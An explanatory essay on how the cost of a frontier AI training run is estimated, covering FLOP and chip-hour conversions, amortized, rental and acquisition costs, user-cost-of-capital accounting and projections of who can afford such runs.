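# What a frontier AI training run costs, and who can afford one

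## What is a frontier training run, and why does it have several prices?

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Tens of thousands of specialized chips run together for weeks or months, and the developer can then release the model in a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. These runs are expensive, and writers on AI policy often use the cost as a rough guide to who can build such a model.

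The price depends heavily on what one counts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used up about $40 million worth of hardware and electricity, and that the hardware had cost about $800 million to buy. Both figures cover only the final run, meaning the computation that produced the released model, and exclude experiments, failed attempts and salaries. Most of the researchers worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development.

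### How a model is trained

A language model guesses the next word in a piece of text. It does this by combining the text with a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Training is the search for parameter values that produce good guesses.

The model's parameters begin with random values. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer's software runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each point the model guesses the next word, and the software compares the guess with the actual next word. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each parameter would have improved the guess, and shifts the parameter that way. Researchers call the average error the loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes the loss as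 a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text, and says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

A pre-trained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. The second stage, post-training, consists largely of reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software changes the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. According to Kaplan, this is the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

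The amount of arithmetic in pre-training is fairly easy to estimate. Processing one token (a word or a piece of one) takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations. The usual rule of thumb is therefore six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^23 operations. Post-training has no such simple rule, because the count depends on how many attempts the developer has the model make and how long each one runs.

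### How big the runs are

The unit in these counts is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication on a computer. The total number of FLOP is the normal measure of a run's size. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, is a measure of a chip's speed.)

*Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a New York Times article translated by the Italian magazine Internazionale, traces the growth of OpenAI's training runs over eight years, from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the largest run in the public record is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 24 times the size of GPT-4's.

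| Model | Year | Estimated training FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | Bhatia |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | Bhatia |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Bhatia |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Bhatia |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | Bhatia |

If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, its training run was almost twice as large as Grok 4's. This growth is in line with Epoch AI's finding that the training computation of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020.

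But a model can be at the frontier without being the largest. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points to a rare disclosure in Kaplan's article that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement concerned most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so the biggest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even so, some of the strongest models of 2026 probably used a fifth of Grok 4's computation or less.

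### Clusters and chip-hours

No single chip could finish such a run in a lifetime, so developers use a cluster, which consists of many AI chips, the servers that hold them, and a fast network that lets them work on one model at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. According to Fortune (2026), the typical AI data center houses clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs running continuously. The largest clusters are now bigger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as PC Gamer reported in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

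One AI chip in use for one hour is a chip-hour. To get from the size of a run to the number of chip-hours, one needs the chip's peak speed, in FLOP per second, and the utilization, which is the share of that peak that training actually achieves. Utilization is always well short of 100 percent, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The conversion is:

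chip-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3600)

The 3600 is the number of seconds in an hour. A run of GPT-4's size requires 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's A100, a common chip when GPT-4 was trained, has a peak of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At one-third utilization, each chip performs 10^14 useful operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^17 per hour, so the run takes about 58 million chip-hours. A cluster of 25,000 chips would need 97 days.

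Chips calculate faster with shorter number formats, so any comparison of peak speeds has to use the same format for both. The number of chip-hours depends just as much on utilization. If utilization fell from one third to one sixth, the same run would take 116 million chip-hours.

A modern run might use 5 × 10^26 FLOP on chips about three times as fast, with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and the same utilization. It would need roughly 420 million chip-hours, or almost six months on 100,000 chips. That is within the range of two to nine months that Epoch AI assumed for training runs in its study of whether AI scaling could continue through 2030.

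### Three ways to price the same run

There are three common ways to price a run's chip-hours or the machines that supply them. The amortized hardware cost is the value the hardware loses during the run, usually plus the cost of electricity. The rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price of renting a chip. The acquisition cost is the full price of buying the cluster used for the run.

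GPT-4's amortized cost is $40 million, and its acquisition cost is $800 million, 20 times as much. Rental estimates usually fall in between. Across the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied, they were about twice as high as the amortized estimates on average.

The gap exists because the developer still owns the chips when training ends. They have lost only some of their value and can be used to train the next model or to serve customers. GPT-4's amortized cost includes only the portion of the cluster's price assigned to the few months of training, based on how quickly newer chips improve, while its acquisition cost includes the full price.

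The amortized cost and the rental cost scale with chip-hours, while the acquisition cost depends on how many chips the developer buys. Suppose the developer in the example above used 50,000 chips instead of 25,000 and finished in seven weeks. At the same utilization, the run would still take 58 million chip-hours, so its amortized and rental costs would barely change, but its acquisition cost would double. There is therefore no fixed ratio between the costs, and Cottier and colleagues note that the ratio depends on when the training happens and how long it lasts.

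People often quote a cost without saying which kind they mean. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues took this as an amortized cost, which would make such a run about 25 times as expensive as GPT-4's. If Amodei meant the price of a cluster, a billion dollars would be only a quarter more than OpenAI's hardware for GPT-4 cost.

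The GPT-4 figures illustrate the gap, but they are 2024 estimates for a model released in 2023 and are now out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers have trained over 30 models at GPT-4's scale, and the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars even on the amortized measure. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site had enough computing power in December 2025 for more than 20 such runs every month. Purchase prices have risen too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the Stargate Abilene data center in Texas, which OpenAI is to use, will cost $32 billion and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4. A site of that size can host many jobs at once, so its price is an upper limit on what a single run requires.

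### Where the figures come from

Almost all of these numbers are outside estimates, because developers rarely publish what a run cost or even how large it was. Bhatia says this is why the New York Times could offer only estimates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, concedes that outsiders cannot see inside AI companies, and proposes that the companies report, among other things, how they divide up their computing power. Kaplan's remark about 10^26 FLOP is useful partly because such remarks are rare, but it gives only an upper limit for most of a group of models, not a figure for any one of them.

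Researchers therefore work from partial information. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched recent releases from the leading companies, the top of the benchmark leaderboards, and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Researchers can often estimate the size of a run by reversing the conversion formula. If a company or a news report gives the number of chips and the length of the run, then chips × hours × 3600 × peak speed × utilization gives the FLOP. Utilization is usually the least certain of these numbers. Assuming 40 percent when the true figure is 30 percent overstates the run by a third.

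An error of a third is small compared with the 20-fold difference between GPT-4's two prices. Better data would make both prices more precise but would not eliminate the difference.

### Why the choice matters

Much of the interest in these costs comes from concern about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of a model that could enable mass harm, such as serious help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Some abilities that point in this direction already exist. OpenAI's announcement of its newest flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to attack it.

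Proliferation, the spread of a capability to more companies, governments, criminal groups or other actors, can happen quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. It did so by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone who downloads such a model avoids the cost of training it, but somebody first has to train it and choose to release it.

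The cost of a run limits how many actors can make that choice. At $40 million, a great many companies, nearly every government and a fair number of rich individuals could afford to train a model like GPT-4. At $800 million, far fewer could. Anyone who plans for only a handful of developers, all known to regulators, is implicitly relying on something like the high figure. Some proposals for international agreements also depend on monitoring every cluster big enough to matter, and backslashN fears that if 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train one.

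Cottier and colleagues recommend amortized costs for studying the economics of training and deploying models over time, and acquisition costs for judging barriers to entry and financial risk. But they use the amortized trend, which grows 2.4-fold a year, to project that the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and conclude that only the best-funded organizations will be able to finance them. By their own reasoning, the acquisition cost, which is 10 to 100 times higher, is a better measure of who can finance a run. A group that wanted to train its own GPT-4 in 2022 needed either $800 million to buy the hardware or an owner willing to rent it that many chips, even though the amortized cost of the run would be only $40 million.

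## What does it cost to use a machine for part of its life?

The hardware used to train GPT-4 was priced at $800 million, but the run's amortized cost was $40 million. Calculating the amortized cost requires deciding how much of a machine's price to assign to the few months it spends on one job. Economists have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century, and national accountants, the statisticians who measure a country's output and wealth, now have methods that apply fairly well to AI chips.

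A machine works for years, so its owner has to spread its price over those years, whereas a company that buys coal burns it and counts the cost at once. Diewert (2005), in *Issues in the Measurement of Capital Services, Depreciation, Asset Price Changes*, calls spreading the price "the fundamental problem of accounting". Hulten (1991), in *The Measurement of Capital*, distinguishes the value of owning an asset from the value of using it for a year. A machine's sale price is a stock, measured at one date, while the work it does over a period is a flow, which economists call capital services. If every user rented their machines, rents would show the price of these services directly. But most owners use their own machines and pay no rent, so economists have to work out what the owners would have to charge themselves.

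### What a machine does and what it is worth

An old light bulb shines as brightly as a new one, but it would sell for less because it will burn out sooner. The example comes from *Cost of Capital Services and the National Accounts* (Schreyer, Diewert and Harrison, 2005), a paper for the experts revising the international rules for national accounts. The bulb's age-efficiency profile, which is the amount of work it does at each age compared with a new bulb, stays flat until it fails. Its age-price profile, which is what it would sell for at each age compared with a new bulb, falls from the first day.

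The two profiles are connected because the price of an asset in a working market equals the value today of all the services it will still provide. Later services are worth less today because money held now can earn interest. At 5 percent interest, $10 a year from now is worth $9.52 today.

The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for government statisticians, has an example of an asset that lasts eight years and loses an eighth of its original capacity each year. The first year's services are worth $10, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the price of a new asset of this kind rises 2 percent a year. Adding up the discounted services gives a price of $40.12 for the new asset and $32.12 for the same asset a year later.

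| Age in years | Work done, compared with a new asset | Price, compared with a new asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 4 | 50% | 29% |
| 6 | 25% | 9% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

After four years the asset does half as much work and has half its life left, so its price has fallen by much more than half. Other patterns are possible. Hulten describes assets that keep their full capacity until they collapse, lose an equal amount each year, or lose an equal percentage each year. Price and capacity fall at the same rate only in the equal-percentage case, which is one reason statisticians like it. That pattern can also fit a large group of machines when it fits none of them individually. If every machine works perfectly until it breaks, but they break at different ages, the group's capacity can decline by a steady percentage.

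An AI chip, like a light bulb, does the same work at five years old as it did when new, as long as it still works. But the amount anyone will pay for its arithmetic falls. Hulten explains that users who want to keep costs down rent machines of each age only while the last one rented still earns its rent, so rents end up in proportion to what the machines produce. If a new chip does twice the work of an old one with the same running costs, it will rent for twice as much. As better chips make computation cheaper, the old chip's rent falls, and so does its price, which is the discounted sum of its future rents. This loss of value with no change in the asset itself is called obsolescence.

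### The user cost

Suppose that a company buys a chip at the start of the year for a price P0, uses it all year, and then sells it for P1. It might seem that using the chip cost P0 − P1. But the company paid P0 a year before it received P1, and in that year the money could have earned a return r somewhere else. To compare the two sums, one has to convert P1 into start-of-year money by dividing it by 1 + r:

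u = P0 − P1 / (1 + r)

The user cost of capital, u, is the lowest rent, paid at the start of the year, that would leave an owner no worse off than if they had invested the money elsewhere. If the rent is due at the end of the year instead, the owner needs u × (1 + r), which is P0 × (1 + r) − P1. The OECD uses this end-of-year version. For its eight-year asset, $40.12 × 1.05 − $32.12 comes to $10, the value of the first year's services. Rents can therefore be calculated from prices, or prices from rents, and Diewert derives the equations for both.

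As an illustration in round numbers, suppose a chip costs $40,000, its owner could earn 10 percent elsewhere, and its expected value after a year is $29,000. That future value is worth $26,364 today ($29,000 divided by 1.1). Subtracting it from the purchase price gives a user cost of about $13,600 for the year, or $1.56 an hour over 8,760 hours. If the owner expects the chip to keep its full value, the user cost is only about $3,600, or $0.42 an hour.

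Depreciation alone understates the cost, as the second case shows most clearly. The chip loses no value, yet using it costs $3,600 because the owner gives up a year's return on $40,000. In the first case the chip loses $11,000 in value, or $1.26 for every hour of the year. An owner who charged only that would get the $40,000 back but earn nothing for a year's use of the money. If rent is paid at the end of the year, the full cost is $15,000, of which lost value is 73 percent and the $4,000 in forgone return is the rest.

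Schreyer and colleagues call it a misconception that depreciation reflects the full cost of using an asset, and they point out that no one who rents out machines could price them that way. According to Diewert, accounting writers in the last century were reluctant to treat the return that owners forgo on their own funds as a real cost of production, though this has since changed. The amortized hardware cost of a training run also leaves out the return on the money invested in the chips.

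The user cost also falls as the chip ages. If the chip keeps losing 27.5 percent of its value every year, its second year costs about $9,900 to use and its third about $7,200. Discounted back to the day of purchase, the costs of all the years add up to the $40,000 price. This solves the accounting problem Diewert describes by assigning each year a share of the price. Because the cost falls with age, a developer who insists on brand-new chips uses them during their most expensive years.

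### Return, depreciation and price change

So far the fall from $40,000 to $29,000 is a single number. Economists split it in two by asking what a brand-new chip of the same model will cost a year from now. Call the expected yearly change in that price i, and call the percentage by which a year-old chip sells below a new one on the same day d, the depreciation rate. Then the new chip will cost (1 + i) × P0 and the used one (1 − d) × (1 + i) × P0. Using this for P1 in the first formula and rearranging gives:

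u = [r − i + d(1 + i)] × P0 / (1 + r)

The first term, r, is the return on the money invested. The second, −i, is the change in the price of this kind of chip. It has a minus sign because a falling price raises the cost of using the chip. The third, d(1 + i), is the loss in value from age alone. Dividing by 1 + r converts the total to start-of-year money.

If an unused chip of the same model will cost $32,000 next year, i is −20 percent. A used one at $29,000 is 9.4 percent below that, so d is 9.4 percent. In end-of-year money, the $15,000 cost of use consists of $4,000 for the return, $8,000 for the general fall in the price of such chips, and $3,000 for ageing. The general fall in price makes up more than half of the cost, and the chip would have lost that value even if it had never been used.

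Statisticians usually prefer real rates, which are rates after subtracting general inflation, because they are more stable and easier to estimate. The answer is the same as long as inflation is subtracted from both r and i. To account for taxes, *The Sensitivity of Capital Services Measurement* (Inklaar, 2008) uses a version by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson that multiplies the user cost by (1 − c − tZ) / (1 − t), where t is the corporate tax rate, c is any tax credit for investment, and Z is the present value of the tax deductions a company can take for each dollar it spends. If the company can deduct the whole price immediately, Z is 1, and without a credit the multiplier is also 1. If the deductions come slowly and Z is 0.85, a 21 percent tax rate raises the user cost by about 4 percent.

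### From user cost to rent

Besides the user cost, a company that rents out chips pays for electricity, buildings, repairs and staff. If these other costs come to 50 cents an hour, the lowest rent that covers everything is $2.06 an hour.

In a competitive market, rents should settle around this level. If they were $3, buying chips to rent them out would return far more than 10 percent a year, so more companies would do it, and the extra supply would push rents down or the price of chips up. If rents were $1.50, companies would stop buying chips, and their price would fall until renting them out was worthwhile again. These adjustments take time. In a shortage, rents can stay above user cost plus running costs for as long as it takes to make more chips. In a glut, they can fall far below that level, because an owner is better off accepting any rent above the running costs than leaving a chip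 idle.

The OECD therefore treats market rents as only a first approximation of what it costs an owner to use a machine. Schreyer and colleagues build their formula on start-of-year prices because the two sides agree on the rent in advance, when the lessor doesn't know what the machine will be worth at the end of the year.

### Expected or actual prices

This leads to a dispute about whether P1 should be the price the owner expected or the price the chip actually sells for. If the chip in the example sells for $35,000 after a year, its use cost $0.93 an hour. If a much better chip comes out and the old one sells for $20,000, its use cost $2.49 an hour.

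The expected resale price is the right one for a decision, because neither a developer planning a run nor anyone judging who will find one worthwhile can know what the chips will later sell for. For a past run, the actual price is also defensible, since it measures what the owner lost, but it includes a good deal of luck. National accountants keep surprises out of the cost of production. They count normal, foreseeable obsolescence as depreciation and record unexpected drops in value separately, as a loss to the owner. The OECD gives the example of electronic calculators, whose arrival in the 1960s suddenly made existing electromechanical machines much less valuable.

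Using actual prices can also make the user cost negative. If a shortage pushes the price of the year-old chip up to $46,000, the formula gives about −$1,800, as if the owner had been paid to use the chip. According to Inklaar, negative values occur in practice mainly because asset prices rise rapidly. Schreyer and colleagues consider these values economically meaningless and report that they tend to appear when researchers mix an expected rate of return with actual price changes. The group recommends pairing a rate of return chosen in advance with expected depreciation and expected price changes.

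I think expected prices are better for most questions about training costs. But nobody can observe an expectation, so two analysts with the same data can disagree about P1 and get quite different costs.

### Which rate of return

The choice of r raises similar problems. Economists can use an internal rate, which is the rate of return at which the user costs of all an industry's assets add up to its actual income after wages and materials. Or they can take an external rate from financial markets, such as the interest rate on corporate bonds.

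The internal rate makes total costs match total income, and it can be calculated without guessing what return investors want. But it requires competitive markets and a complete list of the assets that produced the income, which makes it a poor fit for AI companies. Their income comes from software, research and the trained model as well as from chips, so assigning all of it to the chips would overstate the return on them. If a developer sells its services at a loss, its internal rate could be negative, and its chips would look cheap to use because the business was doing badly.

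The external rate avoids this, but someone has to choose it. In principle it should equal the return on other investments of similar risk. Inklaar, who compared many combinations of methods on US data for 1977 to 2005, used the yield on ten-year government bonds plus the premium that commercial borrowers pay for risk. He found that the choice of rate of return substantially affected the measured growth of capital services, while how he handled price changes mattered less. He preferred the external rate because it was more transparent and robust.

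The OECD cites a Canadian study by John Baldwin and Wulong Gu that seems to conflict with Inklaar's result. They found that including or leaving out price changes mattered much more than switching between expected and actual rates of return. I suspect the two results are compatible, because Inklaar mostly compared different ways of including price changes, and leaving them out altogether is a much bigger change. Both studies also cover whole economies, in which buildings and ordinary machinery carry a lot of weight. The price change matters more for a single fast-ageing asset. The table gives the user cost per hour of the $40,000 chip under different assumptions.

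| Rate of return | Worth $20,000 after a year | Worth $29,000 | Worth $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.39 | $1.41 | $0.22 |
| 10% | $2.49 | $1.56 | $0.42 |
| 20% | $2.66 | $1.81 | $0.76 |

Raising the rate of return from 5 to 20 percent increases the middle figure by 28 percent. Lowering the chip's expected value from $40,000 to $20,000 raises the cost about sixfold at a 10 percent return. An error in the rate of return is therefore acceptable for most purposes, but an error in the chip's expected value can make the estimate useless.

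By convention, the national accounts include only depreciation in the cost of capital that a government owns, which amounts to assuming a return of zero. The OECD sets out objections to taking that literally, because a government that borrows pays interest, and one that pays out of taxes gives up whatever else the money could have done. One suggested alternative to zero is the social time preference rate, which measures how much a society values consumption now over consumption later. The OECD also mentions a real rate of 2.5 percent, which the EU's statistical office suggested for the cost of owner-occupied housing. At 2.5 percent, with no inflation, the chip would cost $1.34 an hour, so a government that accepted this low return would still pay only about 14 percent less than the company in the example.

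### Counting obsolescence once

Obsolescence can enter the formula as depreciation (d) or as a falling price (i), and it is easy to count it twice. The chip loses 27.5 percent of its value over the year, which already includes the falling price. If an analyst uses this figure for d but leaves i at −20 percent, the formula gives $18,900 a year, or $2.16 an hour, which is 39 percent too high. An analyst can also leave obsolescence out by comparing new and used chips on the same day, which gives a d of 9.4 percent, and then setting i to zero. The formula then gives $0.80 an hour, about half the true cost.

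Statisticians often set i to zero so that they don't have to guess at future prices, and Schreyer and colleagues do this in one of their two preferred formulas. The simplification works when an asset's price rises roughly in line with general inflation. Schreyer and colleagues warn that it can introduce a bias when relative prices have a marked trend, as the price of computation does.

Price lists make both mistakes easy. Suppose that next year's new model also costs $40,000 but does 25 percent more work. A given amount of work then costs 20 percent less, and a constant-quality price index, which tracks the price of equal performance, would show that fall. The old model, unused, should now sell for about $32,000. An analyst who compares the used chip at $29,000 with the new model at $40,000 has already counted obsolescence and must set i to zero. Comparing it with the unused old model at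 $32,000 leaves obsolescence out, so i must be −20 percent. Either way, the cost is $1.56 an hour. Jorgenson (1996) makes a similar connection in *Empirical Studies of Depreciation*, a survey of research on used-asset prices, where one model of asset prices can serve for both depreciation and constant-quality price indices.

Economists have argued for decades about which part of the loss in value to call depreciation. Peter Hill proposed adding expected obsolescence to the loss from age. Diewert's *Measuring Capital* (2002, a draft, not the OECD manual of the same title) compares the resulting "time series" depreciation with "cross section" depreciation, which is found by comparing assets of different ages on the same date. Triplett (1996), in *Depreciation in Production Analysis and in Income and Wealth Accounts*, concluded that depreciation is the same measurement in income accounting and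 production analysis. The OECD thinks the right measure depends on its purpose. The chip in the example loses $3,000 if the purpose is to find how much investment would keep an economy's productive capacity intact, which leaves out falling prices, and $11,000 if it is to find how much wealth the owner lost, which includes them.

The larger figure is the relevant one for the cost of a training run, because the owner's wealth is what matters. The split between ageing and price change is mostly useful for forecasting. A 2007 study cited by the OECD found that, after accounting for obsolescence, resold personal computers had lost almost no value from age itself. If AI chips are similar, how fast they lose value depends mainly on how quickly better ones appear.

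### Idle hours

All the hourly figures above divide the yearly cost by 8,760, as if the chip never stopped. But the user cost hardly depends on how much the chip works. Whether it is busy or idle, the owner forgoes a return on the money invested in it, and newer models reduce its price. Diewert assumes that intensity of use has no effect on an asset's value. Hulten considers that assumption dubious for machines in general, since hard use can wear them out. Leaving a chip idle does save electricity and perhaps some wear.

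The cost of a useful hour rises as useful hours fall. A chip that works 80 percent of the time costs $1.95 per working hour, and one that works half the time costs $3.11. Low utilization during training also raises the cost of each useful operation, and the two effects multiply. A company that rents out its chips for 80 percent of the hours and pays 50 cents in running costs for each rented hour needs about $2.45 an hour to break even. That is nearly twice the $1.26 of value the chip loses per hour, even with no excess profit. Idle time and the return on capital may explain part of the twofold gap between rental and amortized estimates, though perhaps not all of it, since the amortized figures of Cottier and colleagues include electricity.

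Idle time matters most to a developer that wants a chip for a single run. If the chip loses value at a steady rate, using it for its first three months costs about $4,000, or $1.81 an hour, provided the developer has other work for it afterwards or can sell it at the going price. A developer that instead leaves the chip idle for the rest of the year before selling it pays the whole year's $13,600 for three months of work, or $6.23 an hour. Selling may also be difficult. Baldwin and Gu doubt that the market prices of used equipment are a good guide when there is no cheap way to sell it, and a group that has trained a model in secret may not be able to sell at all. If that group has no further use for the chip, P1 is zero and the user cost of the three months is the full $40,000, or about $18 an hour.

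## How is the amortized hardware cost of a run worked out?

Cottier and colleagues assume that the developer will have other work for its chips after the run, so they count only the value the chips lose during the run. They calculate that loss from the price of a single chip, then add the cost of electricity. If the developer abandoned the chips after one run, the cost of the run would include their whole price.

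### From one chip to a cluster

Each chip in a cluster sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and fast links to its neighbors, and a network joins the servers. The researchers take the earliest price they can find for a chip and mark it up twice:

cluster price per chip = chip price × server factor × network factor

The server factor comes from Nvidia's DGX, a ready-made server with eight chips. Its price divided by the price of eight separate chips is 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. For every other chip the researchers use the average, 1.64. The network factor is 100/81, or 1.23, because one estimate put the network at 19 percent of the total price of a cluster of Nvidia's H100 chips.

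This evidence is thin, and the factors may be too high. Developers of very large clusters tend to use a more customizable server, for which the researchers found almost no prices. They cite an outside cost breakdown of an H100 server that implies a factor of about 1.4. They also cite a hardware expert who estimated that the network accounts for 10 to 20 percent of the cost of an A100 cluster. Using 1.4 and 10 percent would lower the estimated cost of every cluster by 23 percent.

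### The value lost during the run

A cluster is seldom new when a run begins. To find what it is worth by then, the researchers assume that old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve. Earlier work at Epoch AI had found that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38. To compete, an old chip therefore has to sell for 1/1.38 of last year's price, or about 28 percent less. The $40,000 chip that was worth $29,000 after a year lost value at almost exactly this rate. The formula is:

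start value = cluster price per chip × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The researchers count depreciation on Nvidia's chips from 90 days after release, to allow for delivery. Few developers say when a run began, so the researchers usually work back from the model's publication date. They subtract 60 days for testing and writing up, then the length of the run, or the median of 33 days if the length is unpublished.

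An exact figure for the loss during training would require the number of chips and the length of the run separately. Outsiders more often know only the chip-hours, so the researchers use an approximation:

hardware cost = start value × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.322

The last number, 0.14 × ln 10, is the yearly rate at which a chip is losing value when training starts, about 32 percent. The loss slows as the value falls, so the chip loses only 28 percent over a full year. The shortcut therefore overstates the loss by about a sixth for a year-long run, but by 4 percent for a three-month run.

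The researchers estimate the cost of electricity by multiplying the chip-hours by the server's rated power per chip, the share of that power it draws in practice, an allowance for cooling, and the average industrial price of electricity. They assume that servers draw 75 percent of their rated power with Nvidia's chips and 43 percent with Google's. They add 10 percent for cooling in the data centers of the largest cloud companies and 25 percent elsewhere.

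The table applies all this to the 58 million A100-hours that a run of GPT-4's size needs at one-third utilization. It assumes that training began 1.75 years after the chips became available, that a server draws at most 800 watts per chip, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster price per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
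| Value at the start of training | $30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) | $17,400 |
| Chip-years used | 58 million / 8,760 | 6,600 |
| Hardware cost | 6,600 × 0.322 × $17,400 | $37 million |
| Electricity | 58 million × 0.8 kW × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 | $3 million |
| Total | | $40 million |

The total agrees with the published estimate, and the steps explain the 20-fold gap between the cost of buying GPT-4's hardware and the amortized cost of its training run. A cluster of 25,000 chips would cost about $765 million. It loses 43 percent of its value before training starts, and the run uses up less than 9 percent of what is left.

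Chip-hours are the least certain input. The researchers consider them accurate only within a factor of three. They simulate the combined effect of all their uncertain inputs and find that, for models trained on Nvidia's chips, the amortized cost could be 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. Even that range may be too narrow for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its database, rates the GPT-4 entry "speculative" because the computation estimate relies on secondhand reports. That label is for values that could be off by a factor of 31. The inputs are also becoming harder to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how long they trained several of their largest models.

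### Pricing chips that nobody can buy

Google trains its models on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which it rents out but has never sold. Because TPUs have no sale price, Cottier and colleagues estimated a low figure and a high one. The low figure is a manufacturing cost. They started from an estimate of what it costs to make an H100 with its server and network, $8,665, scaled it by the TPU's speed relative to the H100, and adjusted for the date, since the same speed was more expensive to produce in earlier years. After they removed the server's share, the figure for the TPU v4, released in 2021, was about $2,200. The high figure is what a TPU might have sold for, based on the prices of Nvidia chips with similar speed and release date. For the v4, it is about $12,100.

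The researchers consider the manufacturing cost too low because it leaves out the cost of designing the chip, and the Nvidia price too high because it includes Nvidia's mark-up. So they took the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which is about $5,200. The other versions also come out at a little over $5,000.

Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million, is the second most expensive model in the study. It looks cheaper than GPT-4, although Google used more computation to train it. In the first version of the paper, Cottier and colleagues explain that Google avoids Nvidia's mark-up and that the TPU v4 had lost about half its value in the two years before training.

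The compromise price is debatable because Google could have rented those TPUs to customers at market rates. By the logic of the user cost, the high figure is therefore the better one, and using it would raise Gemini Ultra's hardware cost 2.3-fold. The high figure is also closer to what anyone else would pay for the same computation, since no one else can get TPUs at Google's cost.

### Forty-one models and a trend

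The researchers started with a database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had an estimate of training computation and were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From these they selected the models that ranked among the ten largest by computation at release, which left 41 in the revised version of the paper. Their price data contain 142 entries for 24 types of chip, of which 52 are purchase prices and the rest are rental prices.

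A straight line fitted to the logarithm of cost shows cost rising by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9, so costs double roughly every nine months. The first version, with 45 models, had the same central estimate and a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The line accounts for 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Using the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10 gives a similar slope.

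On average, AI chips make up 44 percent of the amortized cost, the rest of the server 29 percent, the network 17 percent and electricity 9 percent. The split among the hardware items mostly reflects the two mark-ups, since the researchers applied the same network factor to every model and based the server factor on only three comparisons. Only the electricity share varies much from model to model. That share is small, which suggests that expensive power is a minor obstacle for anyone who can pay for the chips, though getting enough power to one site can still be difficult.

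### The billion-dollar run

If the cost grows 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027. The uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range from roughly $560 million, at 2.0-fold growth a year, to $2.3 billion, at 2.9-fold.

That date is now only weeks away. The best-documented recent estimate is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts its cost at $490 million, based on 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is well above the roughly $310 million that the trend from GPT-4 would have given at that point. The highest training cost has hardly risen since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database, in 2023 dollars, and finds that by July 2026 it cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. The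 trend would have given 18 times, or about $740 million.

But the database covers only some models and may be missing the largest recent runs. If the New York Times estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is right, that run would have cost close to $1 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation, or perhaps $700 million after allowing for a year's decline in hardware costs. So the projection looks somewhat high, but by much less than the margin of error on any single estimate.

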